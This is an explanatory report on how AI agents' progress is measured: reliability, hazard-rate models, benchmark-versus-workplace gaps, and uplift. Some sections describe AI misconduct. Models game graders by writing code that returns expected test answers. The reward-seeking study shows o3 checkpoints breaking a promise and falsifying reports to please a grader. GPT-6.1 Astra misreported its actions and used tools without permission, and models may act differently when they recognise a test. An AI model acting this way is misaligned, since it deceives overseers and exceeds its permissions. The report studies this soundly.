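Other findings don't depend on the definition of consistency. Most agents handled failing tools and renamed data fields well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always use the same one.

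An agent's reported confidence could help a user tell which tasks are safe. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that their reported confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't show which tasks it failed. A separate measure is how often an agent gives a success a higher confidence rating than a failure, where random ratings would score 0.5. Scores on this measure have generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models are worse. The most accurate agent in the tracker scores only 0.54, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which results to check.

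The study uses only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and does not include the strongest models of late 2026. Within those limits, it is the most direct evidence on whether reliability has kept up with accuracy, and it suggests that some parts of reliability have improved while others have barely changed.

### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models do appear in a test that Google released on 24 November 2026. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

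*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given several attempts, they also solved every family of question variants at least once. But when a family counted only if the model answered all its variants correctly on repeated runs, the same five averaged 86%. Their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest.

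The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if errors occurred at random. A model that has to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times needs 16 correct answers. With an independent 3% chance of error on each, it would get all 16 right for only 61% of families. The models' errors must therefore cluster in certain families, much as GPT-5's failures clustered in certain tasks.

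The clusters are also partly identifiable. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. A user who knows this can monitor work that depends on reading images.

A stricter scoring rule can also make a saturated test informative again. On the exam, 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each solved between 98.5% and 100% of families at least once, which barely separates them, but the share they solved consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

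Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and these percentages don't describe easy questions in general. The exam also uses single questions without tools, whereas an agent that takes hundreds of steps has more chances both to make a mistake and to notice one. A single round of testing can't show whether consistency is rising.

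### How often models guess

A model that makes mistakes is easier to rely on if it admits when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model can't answer correctly on which it guesses instead of declining to answer. The leading models differ enormously, as the firm's figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) show:

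| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%. That makes about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, so around 93% of the answers it gave were right. A model with the same knowledge and GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing rate would give about 25 wrong answers per 100 questions, and only 70% of its answers would be right. Both models would have 58% accuracy, but the user of the second would have to do far more checking.

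The rate doesn't necessarily fall as models improve. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the firm's general index of ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, yet in both pairs the stronger model guessed more often. Two pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that a company can release a model that is higher on a capability curve than its predecessor and less likely to say that it doesn't know.

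## What results leave open about how the agent works

A pass shows that an agent reached the right end state, but not how it got there. Two agents that work differently can have the same scores and success curve. The difference shows when someone gives them a new kind of task, has them repeat an old one, or changes what their training rewards.

Researchers have examined this problem most closely for the success curve. They agree that success rates fall as tasks get longer, but disagree about why.

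### The half-life proposal

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest explanation, a constant hazard rate, which makes an agent's 50% horizon its half-life. An agent with an even chance of finishing one day's work would then have a one-in-four chance of finishing two days' work.

A constant failure rate would arise if tasks were chains of small subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, and failing any one subtask meant failing the whole task. Ord took the constant rate's good fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks work like this and that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

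The half-life curve has one adjustable parameter, compared with two for METR's logistic curve, and it fitted the 2025 data about as well. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. That ratio is 25%, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The half-life model also explains why the two horizons doubled at the same pace. If the hazard rate halves every seven months, horizons at every success rate double every seven months.

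METR's human testers did not show a constant hazard rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data combine people of different ability.

### A hazard rate that seems to fall

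Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. What changed Ord's mind was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A Weibull curve adds a second number, *k*, to the half-life curve:

success probability = (1/2)^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

As before, *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the 50% horizon. If *k* = 1, the hazard rate is constant. Below 1, it falls as the task goes on, and above 1, it rises. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Here is what these values imply for an agent and a person who both have a ten-hour horizon:

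| Human time of the task | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Agent (*k* = 0.6) | Person (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With *k* below 1, an agent does better on very long tasks than you would expect from its half-life, but worse on short ones. Ord also noticed that *k* had hardly changed as models improved. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout a task, but the rate seemed to fall over the course of the task in the same way as in older models.

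The data aren't enough to choose between the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve, which fits slightly better, even though their 99% horizons differ about twentyfold. The main reason Ord was persuaded that hazard falls is that *k* was below 1 for every model.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

This reasoning treats a curve drawn through many tasks as if it followed one task from start to finish. Each task in METR's suite has only one length, so the success rates at one hour and at three hours come from different tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data can't distinguish a hazard rate that falls during each task from a mix of easy and hard tasks.

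Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy, with a hazard rate of 0.1 an hour, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 1.0 an hour. Neither rate ever changes. The agent's success rate on tasks of *t* hours is e^(−0.1*t*) for the easy ones and e^(−*t*) for the hard ones. An analyst who can't tell them apart sees only the average, and calculates the hazard rate from how steeply that average falls:

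| Human time | Success, easy tasks | Success, hard tasks | Pooled success | Pooled hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 6 hours | 55% | 0.2% | 28% | 0.10 |

The pooled hazard falls from 0.55 to about 0.16 after three hours, although no task's hazard has changed. At that length, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so 94% of its successes are on easy ones, and the pooled hazard mostly reflects their low hazard. A Weibull fit to the pooled column would give a *k* below 1.

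Ord warned about this effect in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao proves that it could fully account for METR's curves. For any logistic success curve with β of 1 or less, such as METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, some mix of constant-hazard tasks would produce exactly the same curve, and so would some mix of tasks with rising hazard rates. More precise measurements of the same kind would therefore not show that hazard falls within a task.

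A mix of tasks would also explain Ord's observation that *k* barely changes between models. If a better model's hazard rate is lower by the same factor on every task, the pooled curve moves toward longer tasks and keeps its shape. The human data combine different people as well as different tasks, which would lower *k* further.

### What repeated runs can identify

Running each task twice helps show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the example, the agent succeeds on 40% of three-hour tasks. If those tasks were all equally hard, it would succeed both times on 16% of them. It instead succeeds both times on 28%, because some of the tasks are easier and its successes are concentrated on those.

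METR's data look like a mix of tasks that a model consistently completes and tasks that it consistently fails. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

Repeated runs can also show how hazard changes during a task. If hazard is constant, an agent has a 28% chance of completing a six-hour task and the same chance of succeeding in both of two runs of a three-hour task, because the total risk is equal. If hazard falls during a task, the later hours add less risk, so a single task must be more than twice as long to match the success rate of two runs. If hazard rises, the single task must be less than twice as long. The multiple is 2^(1/*k*), where *k* now describes individual tasks rather than the pooled curve.

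Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. For models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the typical multiple was about 1.3 on the original suite and 1.4 on version 1.1. That implies a rising hazard rate, the opposite of Ord's revised view. The 95% intervals excluded a constant rate for all five such models on the original suite and for nine of ten on version 1.1. But when Zhao kept only the version 1.1 tasks with measured human times, the intervals for all ten models included a constant rate.

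The test also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of arithmetic, in which a model multiplies and adds numbers from two lists and uses each result in the next step. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed.

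Three further experiments also found that the same steps were harder when they were part of a longer task. In one, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got the first 48 steps right 31.5 percentage points less often when the task had 96 steps. The longer lists in the prompt caused most of the effect for Qwen3-8B and about half of it for gpt-oss-20b.

So a long task can be harder from its first steps. Step-by-step records can distinguish this from a hazard rate that rises during the task, but results recorded only at the end usually can't. If hazard were constant or falling within the 48-step runs, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, it was about 50 percentage points lower than that square on average, so hazard built up faster in the second half for at least some of the problems.

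Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task. The model's error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. This suggests that dividing a long job at points where someone can verify the intermediate result might make agents more reliable, though two small models doing arithmetic are very different from agents writing software. To test this in agents, Zhao recommends that benchmark designers record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and build tasks of different lengths that share the same opening steps.

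### Recall, shortcuts and work aimed at the grader

Even a complete record of when agents fail would not show why they succeed. An agent may work out a solution, recall one from its training data, or find a shortcut in the scoring. On CORE-Bench, for example, an agent could read the answers in a file. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models as routinely taking unintended actions to score well, such as writing a program that returns the expected test answers or training a model on the test set.

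Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked the same as learning to find coins until the researchers moved the coin. To tell which of two explanations for a pass is right, a tester has to create a situation in which they predict different behaviour. For example, a tester can remove published tasks to check for recall, or remove a leaked answer to check for a shortcut.

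It is harder to distinguish an agent that does what its developers want from one that does what it expects a grader to reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores its outputs, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored highly. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, the two agents behave identically, and no number of ordinary tests will tell them apart.

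### The reward-seeking experiment

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, measured it by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too.

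In one experiment, researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as two equivalent ways of building a list. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos, in which graders reward the first style and users prefer the second. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the style that graders reward in its documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the user's.

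The opposing preference is essential because a model that learned only that graders like a certain style might adopt it on the assumption that users would like it too. The researchers used documents rather than a simple instruction because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones, whichever party was on the other side. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed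 much less between checkpoints.

The researchers then replaced programming style with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't finish the task without it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. This is how often they broke the promise:

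| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap was also much larger for the late checkpoint in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports. A benchmark that checked only whether the code worked would count every broken promise as a success. Its scores could not be used to tell a model that always puts the task first from one that does so because it expects a reward.

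Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests. They also tried the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5.

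The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later checkpoints are better at absorbing or remembering the documents, and found that none accounted for the results. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking. It doesn't show how reward-seeking the released o3 was, since that model also had safety training. The researchers also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested.

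### GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can decide that a model behaves too badly to release even if it is more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help, according to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

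Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in its honesty with users about what it had and hadn't done. It had also regressed, she said, by pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

A pass/fail test of capability can miss that an agent misreported its actions or acted without permission, and may even reward acting without permission. If a test checks only the final state, an agent can pass it and then give a false account of what it did. If no human is present to answer questions, an agent that never stops to ask permission has an advantage over one that does. Judging conduct requires other evidence, such as what the agent did along the way, whether it had permission, and whether its report matches the log.

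OpenAI collects this evidence separately. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use. But a model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a higher score can't replace a test of conduct, though a single case can't establish that more capable models generally behave worse. A chart of released models also omits GPT-6.1 Astra, so it leaves out some of what OpenAI could build by September.

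### Whether a forecast needs a mechanism

The record of the 50% horizon suggests that forecasting scores doesn't require knowing how agents produce them. Ord proposed a mechanism in May 2025 and replaced it nine months later, and Zhao challenged the replacement nine months after that. Meanwhile, horizons kept growing at least as fast as METR's first trend line implied. The choice between these accounts made little difference to forecasts of the 50% horizon, because all the curves run close together where METR has the most data. But a forecaster who relied on the wrong mechanism to predict success on very short or very long tasks could have done worse than one who made no such prediction.

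This answer works as long as future tasks, scoring and training resemble past ones. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the pooled curve correctly predicts 40% success on three-hour tasks while easy and hard tasks remain equally common. But a company whose three-hour tasks are all hard will see 5% success. If the tasks had been alike and hazard had really fallen during each one, the company would have seen 40%. Both explanations fit the original results, so a forecaster advising this company has to know which one is right.

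New training methods can make a forecast wrong. When reasoning models arrived, several measures of capability began to rise faster, and a line fitted to earlier models did not predict this. Knowing what drives a trend can help. A manufacturer can predict costs from the date alone while production grows steadily, but when production speeds up or slows down, a rule that links costs to total units made will usually predict better. A forecast of horizons based on the amount and kind of training, rather than on the date, could in principle adjust to changes in the same way, though its accuracy would depend on getting the relationship between training and horizons right.

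A change in incentives can change a score while the underlying ability stays the same. The late o3 checkpoint usually broke its promise and used the forbidden tool when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, but rarely did so when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If a developer began to reward honesty and the model's beliefs changed accordingly, its score on such tasks would fall sharply. A capability chart would show this as a decline, even though the model could still do the work.

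## Test results compared with ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, a program can score them, and they require no prior knowledge of the project. These conditions make the test fair to both agents and people, but few jobs meet all four. Suppose an employee hears that an online shop's checkout is slow for some customers. To turn that into a METR task, someone would have to gather the relevant code and data, decide how fast is fast enough, write a program that checks the speed, and make sure the solution doesn't depend on something only a colleague knows. In the actual job, the employee has to work all this out, which may take longer than the fix.

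METR points out that most jobs also involve other people. Kwa, in the January note for METR, adds that no task in the suite involves back-and-forth between an agent and a person. It is therefore unclear what a very long horizon would mean. For example, the suite can't show whether an agent with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone.

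Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Kwa accepts that this could bias the results. Employers don't choose tasks this way, so ordinary work includes trivial chores, jobs that no agent is close to doing, and requests that nobody could fulfil as written.

### When people judge the whole result

SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as successful if it passes the project's tests. Maintainers, the people who look after a software project, also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and will be easy to change later. When METR asked maintainers whether they would merge agents' patches that had passed the SWE-bench tests, the maintainers said they would reject about half. In separate work, METR found that agents score substantially lower when people grade the whole result instead of relying on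 an automatic check.

Stricter scoring can eliminate a time horizon without changing the trend. The agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and β = 0.6 passes 98% of one-minute tasks. If reviewers rejected half its passing work at every task length, only 49% of its one-minute tasks would be acceptable. Its 50% horizon would disappear rather than fall to five hours, because there would be no task length at which half its work was acceptable. Its 25% horizon would be ten hours and would grow exactly as fast as the old 50% horizon did. Actual rejection rates probably vary with the length and kind of task.

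Some of the rejected patches may have needed only small changes. Contributors to a software project often revise their work after a review, but a SWE-bench run ends when the agent submits its fix. The maintainers' verdicts therefore measure how much of the work was finished at submission.

### Other kinds of work

METR's 2025 comparison across domains found exponential trends similar to the one in software, but the time horizons differed greatly in length. The gap was largest in visual computer use, where an agent has to read a screen and click on the right things. Horizons there were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

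A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If computer use improved at one doubling every seven months, it would reach the 2025 level of software about three to four years later. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would take 19 to 24 months.

Agents have become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures can't update the 2025 ratio because they measure the agent's running time in a simulation, not human time. Leading models are still weak at perception, as the results of *Humanity's First Exam* showed in November 2026.

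METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If so, a single number for "AI's time horizon" would not be very informative unless the type of task were specified.

### Tasks that need judgment

For the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that no program can score. In one, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rate the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

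But the evaluation designs are getting better. Faisal reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". This is consistent with METR finding none of the designs useful if the bar is lower than what METR needs for its own research. A chart of the share of designs METR could use would have stayed at zero all year and hidden the improvement. Very hard benchmarks similarly show almost no progress while scores are near the floor.

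Trend lines are much harder to draw through such results because there are few judgment tasks, people have to grade each answer, and the graders' standards might shift from year to year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short, but said much more work was needed.

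Agents are likely to be weaker on tasks without checkable answers, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and developers have used it heavily for coding and mathematics. Feedback on the choice of a research direction is less certain and may take months to arrive. Still, lower scores on two such tasks can't show whether the lack of a checkable answer caused them, because the tasks also differ from programming in subject and required knowledge.

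### Freelance projects and office tasks

Another way to test agents is to start with work that people already do for money. The Remote Labor Index collects freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design, video, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these success rates:

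| Agent | Projects at least as good as the professional's |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the benchmark's release | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5 led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September, yet it failed more than five of every six projects. The best success rate had risen more than sixfold, though part of that rise may come from the stronger scaffolds used with the three newer models. The rate may still be low because many of the projects are visual, the professional's work sets a high standard, and a client would reject an otherwise good video if one scene were wrong.

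*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models attempted real tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The six included the two models with the highest ECI scores. The employee standard is demanding, and a model that falls just short of it may still save staff a lot of time. But the result shows that the top score on an index is not a sign that a model can take over a job.

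### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe agents doing far more ordinary work than any outside tester can. OpenAI released data on its own research staff in two 2026 reports with the same main title. For the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. From January to July, success rates generally rose, but more than half the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

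The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle "The jagged frontier" and looks at where agents' performance remains uneven. Its estimates include only work that agents completed without human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
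| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Differences in task length may explain some of this 54-point gap.

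METR's formula can turn these success rates into rough horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours and the middle of the next band is about 5.7 hours. A success curve through those two points gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope β | 1.00 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

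The October 50% horizon is almost the same as METR's original estimate for GPT-5, which came out 14 months earlier. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, 18 times as long.

Two things make this comparison unfair to the agents. No human is present during a METR run to interrupt the agent. At OpenAI, a researcher might step in because they needed a result sooner or the plan had changed, and the agent would lose credit for a task it might have finished. METR and OpenAI may also base task lengths on people with different levels of experience. METR times people who are new to a project, and the maintainers of METR's own code were 5 to 18 times faster than such people. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, a task it estimates at three hours could take METR's testers between 15 and 54 hours.

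At the upper end, that difference alone would explain the whole gap. The gap would still matter, because a company estimating how much of its researchers' time an agent could replace needs to know how long its own researchers would take.

### Naam's comparison

Naam's case against the best-known charts of AI progress relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the 80% horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Google's data came from the model card released with Gemini 4 Argon.

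Faisal gives the internal 80% horizons as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, which matches the two-point curve. So the converted horizons must be between six and nine hours. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly found that some components of AI research and development were being automated, but that humans remained involved.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. The choice of measure affects the exact ratios, but the gap remains without the ECI. METR measured GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon directly, and it is still 18 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's own data.

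Another objection is that Anthropic might be far ahead of its competitors. This matters little for the ratios of 33 and 41, which use the same model on both sides. It matters more for Naam's larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These use the best ECI scores on 1 September, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the index, so they compare one company's model with work done at two others. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the same ratio for it.

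The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A benchmark developer tries to remove tasks that can't be solved, but a researcher might ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to finish a job without the necessary permissions. Even a small share of such tasks has a huge effect on an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the agent with a ten-hour horizon and β = 0.6, the effect is as follows:

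| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 10% | 6.9 hours | 19 minutes |
| 15% | 5.5 hours | 6 minutes |
| 17.5% | 4.9 hours | under 2 minutes |
| 20% | 4.3 hours | none |

If 17.5% of tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be 32 times shorter, a drop about as large as Naam's 33-fold gap for OpenAI. Even if the true share is lower, this shows the problem with using the 80% horizon. The gap could reflect a big difference in what agents can do, or a moderate number of tasks that no agent or person could have completed. The same share of impossible tasks would only halve the 50% horizon, so impossible tasks can't explain most of the 18-fold gap at 50%.

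The remaining possible explanations for the gap are differences in context, interventions, the mix of tasks and the standard of success, and any errors in the ECI conversion. Their effects multiply, so a fivefold difference in how the two sources measure human time and a further fourfold loss from stricter scoring would together produce a 20-fold gap. The internal data are strong evidence against reading METR's chart as a forecast of how much of a company's work agents can finish unaided, but only weak evidence that the chart is wrong about METR's own tasks, which are what it measures.

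### A lower level or slower growth

How far ordinary work lags behind test results depends on whether horizons differ only in level or also in growth rate. If horizons at work are always 33 times shorter than on METR's suite, work stays five doublings behind, a delay of 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. If horizons at work instead double only every five months, the gap doubles about every 13 months and the delay keeps getting longer.

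Naam argues that growth is slower too. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, would imply. The scenario's horizons are more than 100 times as long as the internal ones, and Faisal reports that this gap has roughly tripled since June. Growth at METR's rate would not be enough to triple it. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 2.2-fold in four months, so the gap would have grown only that much even if OpenAI's internal horizon had stayed flat. Either the scenario's horizon grew faster than METR's trend, or the internal estimate fell.

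The 80% horizon on the two-point curves also grew slowly, from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months. But the shortest tasks in the bands take two hours, so both values are extrapolations that depend heavily on the slope of the curve. If agents had completed 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, this worse result would have made the curve steeper and more than doubled the 80% horizon, to 36 minutes. Data on short tasks would remove much of this problem.

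The internal 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in those seven months, doubling every five months. That is somewhat slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and faster than its original seven. The October value is inside the two-to-four-hour band. The March value, 51 minutes, is less than half the length of the shortest tasks in the bands, so it depends on extrapolation, though less than the 80% horizons do.

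The tasks may have changed as well, however. OpenAI cautioned that researchers might have changed what they assigned to agents, and that the figures therefore don't isolate changes in capability. Imagine that in March, 80% of the tasks in one band were routine and 20% were hard, while in October only 40% were routine:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine tasks | 40% | 70% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 30% |
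| Overall success | 34% | 46% |

The agents improved by 30 points on routine tasks and 20 on hard ones, but by only 12 overall, because researchers trusted them with harder work. The overall figure could instead overstate improvement if researchers had learned which tasks agents do well and stopped assigning the rest. The September report found that delegation of higher-level and longer tasks became more common during the year, which makes it more plausible that the overall figure understates improvement. But the estimated task length already accounts for part of that change, though tasks can also get harder in other ways.

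Outside OpenAI, the evidence on growth is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains in 2025, and the success rate on freelance projects has risen quickly from a very low base. In April, Epoch AI studied whether progress had sped up and found a speed-up on three of four measures, but it warned that those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no clear speed-up. This may be because agents have no external tools on that test, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to reliably detect a change of pace.

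OpenAI could largely settle the question for its own work by saving a fixed sample of researchers' requests, along with the code as it stood at the time, and giving the same requests to each new model. Reviewers could then judge the results without knowing which model produced them. This would hold the mix of tasks constant and keep most of the vague instructions, missing context and impossible requests that METR's suite leaves out.

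## Trials and surveys of time saved

Success rates like OpenAI's measure how often agents finish a job unaided, but not how much time they save the people who use them. An agent that fails half its jobs can still save a lot of time if the failures are easy to spot, while one that succeeds may save none if somebody has to check every line.

An uplift curve plots the time saved, and is much more work to produce than a score curve. When a new model comes out, testers can run it on an existing task suite in a week or two. Each point on an uplift curve requires people who do some work with the model, an estimate of how the work would have gone without it, and the same kind of work as at every other point. A person can't do the same job for the first time twice, so the estimate has to come from other people, other tasks or a guess. The kind of work is also hard to keep the same, because people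 start to do different work once they have AI.

### Time, output and value

Besides time saved and value, studies of uplift often measure weekly output per worker, such as the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that a project accepts.

Counts of output are easy to collect but also easy to inflate. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI can write longer code with no added functionality, and that developers can split one change into several pull requests.

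Time saved also depends on which tasks one counts. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* separates uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose a developer used to spend a 40-hour week fixing bugs. With AI, the developer fixes bugs twice as fast and builds dashboards ten times as fast, and now spends 20 hours on each. Without AI, an hour of dashboard work was worth only 30% as much as an hour of bug fixing, so the developer did none.

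| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 40 hours of bug fixing now take 20 | 2x |
| New tasks | This week's work would have taken 40 + 200 hours without AI | 6x |
| Value | 40 + 0.3 × 200 = 100, compared with 40 before | 2.5x |

All three figures are correct for the same week. A study limited to what people now do with AI will find roughly the sixfold gain, although the employer gets 2.5 times the value.

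### The 2025 trial

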